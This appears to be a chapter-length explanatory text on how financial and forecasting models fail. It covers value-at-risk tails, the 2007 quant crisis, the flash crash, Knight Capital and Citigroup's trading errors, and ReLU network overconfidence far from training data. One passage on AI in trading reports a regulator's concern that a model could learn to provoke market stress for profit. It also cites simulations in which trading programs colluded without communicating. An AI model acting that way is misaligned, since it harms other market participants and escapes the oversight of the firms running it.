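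The simplest way to calculate value-at-risk assumes that daily returns follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Suppose a $100 million portfolio has an average daily return of zero and a standard deviation of 1%, or $1 million. In a normal distribution, returns fall more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average on 1% of days, so the value-at-risk is $2.33 million.

Market returns have heavier tails than this. A common alternative is Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but has far more extreme values. Its variance is 3, so dividing by √3 gives it the same standard deviation as the portfolio. The probability of a fall of more than k standard deviations is then

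½ − (1/π) × [arctan k + k/(1 + k²)].

For k = 5 this is 0.00162, or one day in 617. The normal distribution gives 0.000000287, or one day in 3.5 million. With 252 trading days in a year, the two distributions compare as follows.

| | Normal | Student's t, three degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 99% value-at-risk | $2.33 million | $2.62 million |
| Average loss on the worst 1% of days | $2.67 million | $4.04 million |
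| Average wait for a fall of five standard deviations | About 14,000 years | About two and a half years |

The two value-at-risk figures are so close that the wrong distribution is hard to detect, although the waiting times differ by a factor of more than 5,000. A bank that used the normal figure of $2.33 million would expect 2.5 losses a year above that amount. If the t distribution were correct, it would see about 3.5, and nobody could distinguish the two rates from one year's results. The calculation has the same weakness as a clean test record for software, because a few years of ordinary days contain almost no information about extreme ones.

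Value-at-risk can also cause selling. When prices become more volatile, the figure rises even if the portfolio has not changed, and a trader who was within the limit may have to sell. If many banks use similar models and limits, they sell together, as the portfolio insurers did. In 2016 the Basel Committee decided to base this capital requirement on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, instead of value-at-risk. Expected shortfall reflects the size of extreme losses, but there are still very few examples from which to estimate them.

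### The quantitative funds of August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that picked shares by computer lost more than they ever had. These funds were "market-neutral", meaning they bought some shares and sold an equal value of borrowed ones so that the effects of a general rise or fall in the market would cancel out. David Viniar, chief financial officer of the bank Goldman Sachs, described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

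On a normal distribution, a single fall of that size would not be expected in the lifetime of the universe. Even the t distribution above would produce one only about every 290 years, and several in a row would be practically impossible if each day were independent. The better explanation is that Goldman estimated its standard deviation from a period when similar funds were not all selling the same shares.

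The funds kept their holdings secret. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, therefore simulated a simple strategy of the same kind. Each day it bought the previous day's losers and sold the winners, giving share i the weight

−(1/N) × (yesterday's return on share i − yesterday's average return),

where N is the number of shares. The strategy profits when prices that have moved apart come back together, and loses when they keep moving apart. On 7, 8 and 9 August it lost 1.16%, 2.83% and 2.86%. Its daily standard deviation in 2006 had been 0.52%, which makes the three-day loss a move of 7.6 standard deviations. On 10 August it gained 5.92%, and it ended the week down only 0.43%.

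Real funds magnified such moves with borrowed money. Before trading costs, the strategy had earned an average of 0.57% a day in 1998 but only 0.13% in 2007, so a fund needed more than four times the leverage to earn as much. Khandani and Lo calculated returns at 8:1 leverage by the regulatory measure, which means $4 of long positions and $4 of short positions for every $1 of capital. At that level, the daily losses became 4.64%, 11.33% and 11.43%, and Friday's gain became 23.67%.

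Khandani and Lo proposed that at least one large fund or bank trading desk had quickly sold its holdings, possibly to cover losses on mortgage investments. Its trades pushed down the shares it owned and pushed up those it had sold short. Other funds had built similar portfolios from the same historical data, so they lost money too. Many of them then cut their positions, which moved prices further in the same direction. The broad stock market rose on the 7th and 8th, so a general sell-off is an unlikely cause. The rebound on the 10th also suggests that the selling had distorted prices temporarily and that the relationships the funds relied on still held.

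Cutting positions was sensible for each fund but expensive. A fund that started with $100 on Tuesday morning and followed the leveraged strategy would have had about $75 by Thursday's close. It would have recovered to $93 on Friday if it had kept its positions, but only to $84 if it had halved them on Thursday night. A lender that demanded its money back would have forced the fund to cut its positions.

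Khandani and Lo called their account tentative because they had only indirect evidence. Their follow-up (2011) used transactions data and dated the start of the episode earlier. They found signs that funds had reduced their positions throughout July, with a short burst of selling on the morning of 1 August and a longer one on 6 August. From 8 August, firms that normally profited by buying what others were selling also withdrew some of their money. The data support the general explanation but do not identify the seller.

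### Nike and Cisco in 2001

Companies that order goods based on forecasts face a similar problem, because suppliers act on their orders months before anyone sees the final sales. Two large American companies discovered expensive errors in their orders within a few months of each other.

Nike started using demand-planning software from i2 Technologies in 2000. In February 2001 it warned investors that quarterly sales would be about $100 million lower than expected, partly because the new system had left it with too many of some shoes and too few of others. Philip Knight, Nike's chief executive, complained about what the company had got for the $400 million it spent on the project. i2 replied that its share was about a tenth, and that Nike had customised the software heavily and ignored advice to introduce it in stages.

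In a 2004 article for *CIO* magazine, Christopher Koch described software that ran slowly and crashed because it could not handle the number of products Nike sold. Its forecasting and supply programs stored data in different formats, and staff had to move some of the data by hand. Nike executives admitted to Koch that they could have taken more time and prepared the planners better. The two companies' accounts are compatible, since the software did not work properly with Nike's other systems and Nike's managers chose to rely on it before it did. Nike later moved its shorter-term shoe planning to a different system that relied more on actual orders and less on forecasts.

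Cisco, a network-equipment maker, had a reputation for excellent information systems. In late 2000 its sales were growing by more than 60% a year, and customers were waiting months for some products. To shorten the wait, Cisco built up stock and committed to buying more components. Then the boom in internet and telecoms spending ended. Sales in the quarter to April 2001 fell 30% from the quarter before, and Cisco wrote off $2.25 billion of excess inventory. John Chambers, its chief executive, compared the downturn to a hundred-year flood.

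Few people had predicted such a sudden fall, so Chambers had a reasonable case, but some of the demand had never existed. Customers who feared a long wait had placed the same order with several suppliers, intending to cancel the extras when one delivered. Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang had described this behaviour in 1997, so Cisco could have known about it. Scott Berinato, also writing in *CIO*, reported in August 2001 that Cisco's planning models had assumed continued growth, and that some competitors with simpler tools had cut their forecasts months earlier.

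Nike's problem was closer to a software bug, whereas Cisco's software seems to have worked as intended. Cisco's managers relied on a relationship between orders and sales under conditions where it no longer held. During a shortage, an order is much weaker evidence that somebody wants the product. Better software might have warned them earlier, but the managers decided how much stock to commit to and could have discounted the orders.

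### How ordering by forecast magnifies demand

Orders can swing more than sales even when nobody places duplicate orders and the software has no faults. This is called the bullwhip effect, because a small change in customer demand becomes a large change in orders further up the supply chain. Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000) calculated how much of the effect comes from forecasting and delivery delays in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*.

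Suppose a shop's weekly demand D varies randomly around a constant average, with variance Var(D). The shop forecasts demand as the average of the last p weeks. Deliveries take L weeks, so it aims to have enough stock, including goods on the way, for L weeks of forecast demand plus a fixed safety margin. Each week it orders enough to replace what it has just sold, plus any change in this target:

order = last week's demand + L × (new forecast − old forecast).

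When the average moves on by a week, it gains last week's demand and drops the demand from p weeks earlier. The forecast therefore changes by the difference between those two numbers, divided by p. Substituting this gives

order = (1 + L/p) × last week's demand − (L/p) × demand p weeks earlier.

If demand in different weeks is independent, the variance of the order is the sum of the squared coefficients times Var(D):

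Var(order) / Var(D) = (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

The formula gives a lower bound if the shop also adjusts its safety margin as it learns how variable demand is. With a delivery time of four weeks and a ten-week average, the ratio is 1 + 0.8 + 0.32 = 2.12, so the shop's orders have more than twice the variance of its sales even though average demand has not changed.

A shop that bases its stock target on average sales over the past ten weeks can overreact to one unusual week. If customers buy 100 extra units that week, the shop replaces them and raises its target by 40, so it orders 140 extra. Ten weeks later the unusual week drops out of the average, and the shop orders 40 fewer than it otherwise would. Its supplier sees a surge and then a slump, and may treat both as changes in customer demand.

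The effect compounds along the chain. If three companies in a row each have L = 4 and p = 10, and each forecasts only from the orders it receives, the variance of the last company's orders is at least 2.12³, or about 9.5, times the variance of customer demand. If all three can see the shop's sales, the same formula applies with their delivery times added together, and the bound falls to 6.28. Chen and colleagues concluded that sharing sales data reduces the bullwhip effect but does not remove it.

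Lengthening the average from ten weeks to 40 also helps, reducing a single shop's ratio to 1.22. But the shop then takes much longer to notice a lasting change in demand, such as the one that surprised Cisco. Shorter delivery times don't cause this delay, though they usually cost money.

### US guidance on model risk

On 4 April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on models, numbered SR 11-7 by the Federal Reserve. It covered losses from models that were wrong and from sound models used for the wrong purpose, which would include applying a model outside the conditions it was built for. It asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, document their limits and validate them before use. Validation meant checking a model's theory and data, monitoring it in use and comparing its forecasts with what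 happened. The guidance also asked for "effective challenge", meaning criticism by qualified people independent of the model's developers and with enough authority to get the model changed.

These requirements address many of the errors in this period. An independent reviewer could have asked what a value-at-risk model assumed about extreme losses, or whether a trading strategy depended on finding buyers. The guidance also told banks to look for assumptions that several of their models shared. But a bank could not examine its competitors' portfolios, so even a thorough validation might have missed the crowding of August 2007. The guidance did not cover hedge funds or manufacturers, although *SR 11-7 Just Got Replaced After 15 Years* (2026), by the compliance-document vendor RiskTemplate, notes that financial technology firms, insurers and asset managers also borrowed from it.

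The agencies withdrew SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026 and issued a replacement. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says the new version is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. RiskTemplate reports that the earlier threshold was $1 billion and that the new definition of a model is narrower. The consultancy Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* says the new guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks, but still covers other AI models.

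## Automated trading errors and the limits placed on them, from 2010

The crash of October 1987 took most of a trading day. By 2010, computers placed most of the orders in US markets, and a crash could begin and end within half an hour.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, then recovered to finish the day down 348. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate US futures and shares, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The commissions expressed no view on it.

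The staff traced the crash to an investment company that sold 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against falling share prices. E-mini contracts are futures on the S&P 500 index. The report did not name the company, but CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) said it was widely reported to be Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas, which denied intending to disrupt the market.

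The company's program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and on 6 May it finished in 20 minutes. According to an edited summary of the report in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), the same company had once taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, using manual orders and programs that took account of price and time.

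A volume target is reasonable if high volume means that many people want to buy. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth, and the program's own sales can set this off. Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, the program sells S a minute, and each contract it sells changes hands k times in all. Total volume is then 10,000 + kS, and the program's sales settle where

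S = 0.09 × (10,000 + kS), or S = 900 / (1 − 0.09k).

If k is 1, the program sells 989 contracts a minute. If k is 6, it sells 1,957 a minute, even though the number of investors who want to own them hasn't increased. If k is above 11.1, the program sells faster every minute without levelling off.

High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within seconds and rarely hold positions for long, bought some of the program's first contracts that afternoon and soon began selling them. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 p.m., as contracts passed from trader to trader, they traded over 27,000 but added only about 200 to their holdings. Orders to buy E-minis had shrunk to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price fell 1.7% in those 15 seconds.

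At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Investors often leave stop orders, which sell once the price drops to a chosen level, and one such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The safeguard halts trading when a chain of these orders would move the price too far, which for the E-mini meant six index points, or about 0.6%. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but could not trade, according to *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues. The market then reopened with an auction like the one that starts each day, and prices steadied and began to rise.

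Many individual shares kept falling after the futures had turned. Firms that normally stood ready to buy had built automatic pauses into their systems so that staff could check whether a sharp price move was real. Each pause was sensible, but the same falling prices triggered many of them, so many buyers withdrew at once. Some market makers, who had to quote a price at all times, had left "stub quotes", which were offers to buy at a penny or sell at $100,000 that they never expected anyone to accept. Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels.

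### Disputes over the cause

CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, objected that the report overstated one customer's role. It said the customer accounted for less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes of steepest decline, and sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. The company had an interest in defending its market and its customer, but its figures are consistent with the official ones. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and the other 40,000 in under six minutes afterwards. Prices recovered after the pause even though the program was selling more than twice as fast, which suggests that the lack of buyers mattered at least as much as the program's selling.

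The 5% figure understates the program's effect, however, because much of the volume was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. A more useful measure is the net trading of investors who were building up positions. In those 13 minutes, the sellers among them sold over 80,000 contracts net, while the buyers bought only about 50,000. If the program had not sold its 35,000 and everyone else had acted the same, these investors would have bought slightly more contracts than they sold.

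Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade that day and on the previous three, using codes that identified over 15,000 accounts. They classed 16 very active accounts as high-frequency traders. These accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them on any of the four days, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. The link between price changes and their buying and selling showed no statistical change when the market crashed. This counts against the popular idea that high-frequency traders suddenly started behaving differently, but leaves open whether their usual behaviour made the fall worse. The regulators' staff had relied partly on an early version of the study, and all four authors had been CFTC employees or contractors, so it does not independently confirm the official account.

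In 2015 the US government named a new suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London. He used "spoofing", placing orders he intended to cancel, to give a false impression of supply. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) describes a program that kept four to six very large sell orders a few price steps above the market and moved them whenever the price came near. On 6 May 2010 the program changed its orders over 81,000 times, and only 81 contracts traded. The orders made up 20–29% of all E-mini sell orders. Sarao admitted contributing to the imbalance between sellers and buyers and pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud.

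Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, doubted that Sarao could have caused the crash. They reconstructed the full list of waiting orders to the millisecond and found that imbalances far from the current price had almost no effect on later prices. The timing also makes it less likely that he was the cause, since he cancelled his orders at 2:40 p.m., about a minute before the steepest fall began. He may have made an unsettled market slightly worse earlier in the day. His admissions are weaker evidence about the crash than about the spoofing, because they were part of a settlement and nobody tested them at a trial.

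Aldrich and colleagues also questioned whether the five-second pause caused the recovery. Reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund had been reaching the market later and later, with nothing to mark them as old. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began labelling them as late, and the recovery followed at once. Traders may have come back because they could trust their data again. Aldrich and colleagues called this idea preliminary in their draft, and the pause may itself have allowed the data to catch up.

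### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The selling program of 2010 followed its owner's instructions. In 2012, a bug made Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, buy and sell billions of dollars of shares by mistake. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, describes how this happened.

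Knight's router split each customer order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, counted the shares it had traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would send child orders indefinitely if switched on.

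In July 2012 Knight added code to handle small investors' orders under a new scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once activated Power Peg. Reusing the flag was safe only if the Power Peg code was gone from all eight of the router's servers. A technician installed the new code over several days from 27 July and missed one server. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

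From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. Over the next 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies.

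Knight's staff tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, but incoming orders still carried the flag, which then activated Power Peg on those servers too. Reverting to the previous version is a common response when a system fails after an update, but it works only if the old version can handle what the system is now receiving. Knight had no instructions for when to disconnect the router instead.

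By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions and merged with Getco, another trading firm, in July 2013.

Knight already had limits that could have contained the loss. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but it wasn't connected to any system that could stop orders. The positions grew by almost $150 million a minute on average, so they would have reached that limit in about a second. A firm-wide limit would have to be much higher, but even one of $500 million would have stopped the trading in under four minutes. Knight's other checks came before the router and found nothing wrong because the customers' orders were valid.

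The SEC also criticised how narrowly Knight had responded to an earlier error. In October 2011 one of its trading desks used data from a weekend test to quote real prices on Monday morning, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

### Limits on orders, prices and whole markets

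Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, was meant to prevent errors like Knight's and was already in force when Knight's occurred. It requires brokers to block orders outside set limits on size or price, apparent duplicates, and orders that would take a customer or the firm past a limit on credit or capital. Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule, with a fine of $12 million. Such limits work well against one firm's runaway orders if they are applied at the last point before the exchange. They would not have stopped the selling program of 2010, even if they had covered futures, because the program sent small orders at market prices for an investor with a $75 billion portfolio.

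Price bands limit the damage no matter who is at fault. In June 2010 the exchanges began pausing trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. From April 2013 they replaced these pauses with limit up-limit down, which blocks trades too far from the average price of the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band extends 5% on either side of that average. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. Accenture could not have traded at one cent under this rule, since the band around $39.98 would have ended at about $37.98.

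A steady fall can stay inside the band, because the average follows the price down. A share losing 1% a minute is never much more than 3% below its recent average, yet after an hour it has lost 45%. Bands can also disrupt trading. On 24 August 2015, when US shares fell sharply at the opening, the bands caused nearly 1,300 pauses. Many were in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Traders could not easily value a fund while some of the shares it held were not trading.

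To limit market-wide falls, the exchanges now halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 drops 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20% they close for the day. These thresholds would have stopped trading in the flash crash, because the main indices were already down over 4% that afternoon before they fell a further 5–6%. Exchanges used the 7% halt four times in March 2020. It would not have stopped Knight's trading, because Knight's purchases and short sales were nearly equal and pushed different shares in opposite directions.

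The SEC's Regulation SCI, adopted in 2014, requires exchanges, clearing houses and some large trading venues to test their systems, keep backups and report serious faults. It has made failures more visible but has not ended them. In January 2023 the New York Stock Exchange skipped the opening auction for more than 2,800 securities after a manual error involving its backup system. The regulation does not generally cover brokers such as Knight. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

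### Citigroup's mistaken basket, May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the order came to about $444 billion.

The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority explains why the trader did not notice the mistake. The screen had a field showing the order's total value, which should have made the mistake obvious. The field relied on an index price from an outside data feed, and when the feed was unavailable, the price defaulted to −1. The system multiplied 58 million by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale of $58 million.

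The system then displayed 711 warnings in one window, with 18 visible at a time. The trader could override all the soft-limit warnings with one click, and did so without scrolling down. The warning about the basket's total size gave no figure because it relied on the missing market data. A last confirmation box did show a total of about $196 billion, but the trader still missed the mistake and clicked "OK". The outcome then depended on the limits that nobody could override.

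| What happened to the orders | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Blocked by hard limits | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still live when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup's hard limits in London applied to each company's shares separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares. An order for $1.9 billion of one company's shares therefore passed, regardless of how many other companies' shares were in the same basket. The bank's New York desk had limited the value of the whole basket since 2013, most recently to $4 billion, but the bank had never introduced such a limit in London. The FCA concluded that it would have stopped the entire basket.

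Most of the later suspensions came from a control on the rate at which orders sent messages, which was unrelated to the size of the basket. Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved too far, but it stopped only eight orders. Staff had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% during the turbulence of March 2020 and never reviewed it.

Spreading the sales over the day did the most to limit the damage. In 14 minutes the program sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of what it had received. Even so, an index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million.

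The trader noticed the mistake before the staff responsible for monitoring did. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks, describes two monitoring failures. One team's software hid 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. A second team was on leave, and the colleagues covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The PRA also found that Citigroup tested each system separately and never followed an order through all of them. It had been warning the bank about its trading controls since 2018. The two regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in total.

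Within two weeks Citigroup added a $4 billion basket limit in London, cut the limit for each company's shares to $250 million and returned the price control to 5%. These changes would stop a repeat of the mistake. But $4 billion is 69 times what the trader intended to sell, so a smaller error, such as an extra zero, would pass the basket limit. A much lower limit would block some of the desk's genuine orders.

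### The crypto liquidations of 10 October 2025

Cryptocurrency exchanges operate around the clock in many countries, and no authority can halt them all at once. Much of the trading is in perpetual futures, contracts with no expiry date that let people bet on a price with mostly borrowed money. If losses use up nearly all of a customer's deposit, the exchange's software closes the position, which traders call liquidation.

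The price at which this happens follows from the size of the deposit. Let P₀ be the price when a customer buys, L the leverage (the value of the position divided by the deposit) and m the smallest share of the position's value that the exchange allows the remaining deposit to reach. Ignoring fees, liquidation comes when the price falls to

P = P₀ × (1 − 1/L) / (1 − m).

With a maintenance margin, m, of 1%, a customer with tenfold leverage can withstand a price fall of about 9% before the position is closed, and one with twentyfold leverage only about 4%. Closing these positions means selling, which pushes the price towards the level at which the next customers' positions are closed. The portfolio insurers of 1987 also sold because prices had fallen, but they had some choice about when to sell.

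Late on Friday 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened a further 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin, which had been above $120,000 that day, fell to about $105,000, and many smaller currencies lost far more. CoinGlass, a data company, counted over $19 billion of liquidations in 24 hours, affecting about 1.6 million traders. The true total may have been higher, because some exchanges do not publish every liquidation.

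On Binance, the largest exchange, some of the damage came from how its software valued deposits. USDe, a token designed to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents there while staying close to a dollar on other markets. Binance valued customers' deposits at its own prices, so customers who had deposited USDe could lose their positions because of the drop. Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation and changed how it calculated these prices.

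Several exchanges also ran short of buyers for the failed positions, so they closed profitable ones to balance their books. A trader who had bet on one currency rising and another falling could have the profitable bet closed and be left with the losing one.

A pause might have given customers time to add money and traders time to notice that USDe was cheap on one exchange. It would have done less to limit the fall in bitcoin, which was partly a response to real news and was not fully reversed in the following weeks. Halts are also riskier for an exchange that lends to its customers, because it cannot sell their positions during the halt, even if the price keeps falling elsewhere. If only one exchange stopped, sellers would probably move to the others.

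### Official views on AI in trading

Regulators' main concern about AI in trading is that many firms could make the same decision at once. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms relying on similar models or data could take similar positions and sell together in a crisis. This had already happened with much simpler programs in August 2007. The committee also raised the possibility that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. There is no known case of this in a real market. The nearest evidence comes from simulations by the finance researchers Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, in which trading programs learned to collude without communicating.

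The International Organization of Securities Commissions, which brings together the world's market regulators, reported in March 2025 that firms were using AI in trading, investment advice and trade monitoring. It listed dependence on a few suppliers among the risks. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which advises the G20 countries, said that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring the technology and lacked data.

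Public bodies have disagreed about whether to act on AI in finance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it did not plan new rules for AI because existing ones already applied. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the British authorities for a "wait-and-see" approach and called for AI-specific stress tests. In June 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission withdrew a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest that arise when brokers and advisers use predictive software with their customers.

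The FCA's position is strongest for errors within one firm, because a limit on order size works the same way whether the order came from a learned model, an older router or a human trader. It is weaker when many firms sell at once, because each can stay within its own limits. Stress tests could reveal some of this joint selling in advance if firms disclose enough about their models to make the tests realistic.

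## Why learned models fail on unfamiliar inputs, and methods for detecting it, from 2014

Investigators could point to the faulty lines of code that programmers had written at Knight Capital and that ruined the firm, but a learned model has no such lines. It is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training so that the formula's outputs match past examples. The formula produces an output for any input of the right size and type, because multiplication and addition always give a result. Unlike Ariane 5's guidance unit, which raised an error when a number did not fit, a learned model raises no error for an unfamiliar input unless somebody adds a separate check.

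Classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, make this worse by attaching a confidence to every answer. A typical classifier calculates a score f_k for each of its K categories and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_k = e^(f_k) / (e^(f_1) + … + e^(f_K)).

The classifier's probabilities always add up to 1 across its categories, even when the input belongs to none of them. In December 2014 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune reported that they had generated images that looked to people like static or abstract patterns, but that a leading classifier labelled as robins, cheetahs and armadillos with more than 99% confidence.

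### How trees and neural networks extrapolate

Suppose the warehouse forecasts daily sales of its bottled drink from the temperature. It sells 100 bottles on a 20-degree day and 10 more for each extra degree. The hottest day in its records was 30 degrees, when it sold 200 bottles.

Many business forecasters use decision trees, usually hundreds of them combined. A tree sorts days with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the temperature is above 28, and predicts from past sales in the matching group. A 40-degree day falls into the same group as a 30-degree day, so the forecast is still about 200 bottles. Similarly, every future date falls into the same group as the most recent past dates, so a tree that relies on the date cannot continue a growth trend.

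Most neural networks of this period use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Combining these functions produces a graph made of straight pieces. Beyond the last bend, the graph continues at the same slope indefinitely, so a network that has learned a slope of 10 bottles per degree forecasts 300 bottles at 40 degrees.

Neither forecast is based on data from 40-degree days. Customers might buy 400 bottles, or stay indoors and buy 50. Flat extrapolation is safer when the input is wrong. If the weather service switched to Fahrenheit, a 30-degree day would arrive as 86, and the network would forecast 760 bottles while the trees stayed near 200. But the trees would do worse in a real heatwave. A cap on orders involves the same trade-off, although nobody deliberately chose the limit on the trees' forecasts.

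### Why confidence can approach 100% far from the data

Far from the origin, each category's score in a ReLU classifier changes linearly with distance. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the classifier's confidence therefore tends to 1 as inputs move away from the origin in almost every direction.

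The proof starts from the fact that a ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and that within each region every score is linear. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The regions are convex, so a straight path that leaves one can never re-enter it. Since there are only finitely many, the path must eventually enter a region and stay there. From then on, the score for category k is

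f_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k,

where v_k and a_k are fixed. One category, k*, will almost always have the largest value of v_k · x. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by e^(f_k*) gives its confidence as

1 / (1 + Σ e^(f_l − f_k*)),

where the sum runs over the other categories l. Each difference f_l − f_k* falls towards minus infinity as α grows, so every term in the sum vanishes and the confidence tends to 1. With two categories whose scores move apart by 0.5 for each unit of α, and no fixed difference, the confidence is 73% at α = 2 and 99.3% at α = 10. At α = 20 it is 99.995%, although the input is now further from anything in the training data.

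Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, makes confidence approach 1 more slowly, but the limit is still 1. Refusing to answer when confidence is below a threshold does not help either, because these inputs get the highest confidence.

The theorem does not strictly cover images, because pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up images of random noise until their networks were 99.9% confident, then moved the pixel values back into the valid range. On each of four standard image sets, over 98% of the resulting images still received more than 95% confidence. They also showed that an older design, the radial basis function network, gives nearly equal probabilities to all categories far from its training data, so the problem comes from the architecture rather than from learning itself. In 2020 Agustinus Kristiadi, Hein and Philipp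 Hennig showed that treating a ReLU network's last layer of weights as uncertain can keep its confidence below 1 however far the input is from the training data. This does not guarantee low confidence on inputs closer to that data.

### Models that score equally in testing

Two models can pass the same test and extrapolate differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could return many models that score about equally well on held-out data. Their simplest example is a forecast of an epidemic. In the standard model, each infected person passes on the disease at a rate β per day and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, when nearly everyone can still catch it, infections grow at the rate

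β − 1/D.

Early case counts reveal this difference but not β and D separately. Suppose infections are growing at 10% a day. That fits β = 0.6 with D = 2 days, and equally β = 0.15 with D = 20 days. But the later course depends on the product βD, the number of people each case infects at the start, which is 1.2 for the first pair and 3 for the second. The share of the population infected at the peak is

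1 − (1 + ln βD) / βD,

which gives 1.5% for the first pair and 30% for the second. In a city of a million, one forecast is for about 15,000 people ill at once and the other for 300,000. In D'Amour and colleagues' simulation, arbitrary settings such as the starting value of D decided which forecast came out. More decimal places in the early fit would not have helped, but a separate measurement of how long patients stay infectious would.

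The same thing happens with real data. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models to predict eye pressure from genes, each using a different choice among genetic variants that tend to occur together. The models did about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study, but their performance varied widely on non-British participants. A model's rank on the British test was only weakly correlated with its rank on the non-British test (0.135). In image recognition, they trained 50 copies of one network that differed only in their random starting values. All scored close to 75.9% on the standard test, but their scores differed more on stress tests. D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences in language processing, medical imaging and predictions from health records.

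Underspecification is a different fault from learning a misleading clue. One skin-cancer classifier relied on ink that surgeons had drawn around suspicious moles, because the ink did predict cancer in the training pictures. Any model with the best possible score on those pictures would have used it. Underspecified models differ from one another even when a sound model would have scored just as well, so a company that retrains its forecaster every month can change how the forecaster handles rare inputs while the test score stays the same.

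### Scores and thresholds for unfamiliar inputs

The usual safeguard is a second calculation that scores how familiar each input is and rejects those below a threshold. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the version that uses the classifier's own confidence as the score. Other versions use the distance to the nearest training examples, or how much several separately trained models disagree.

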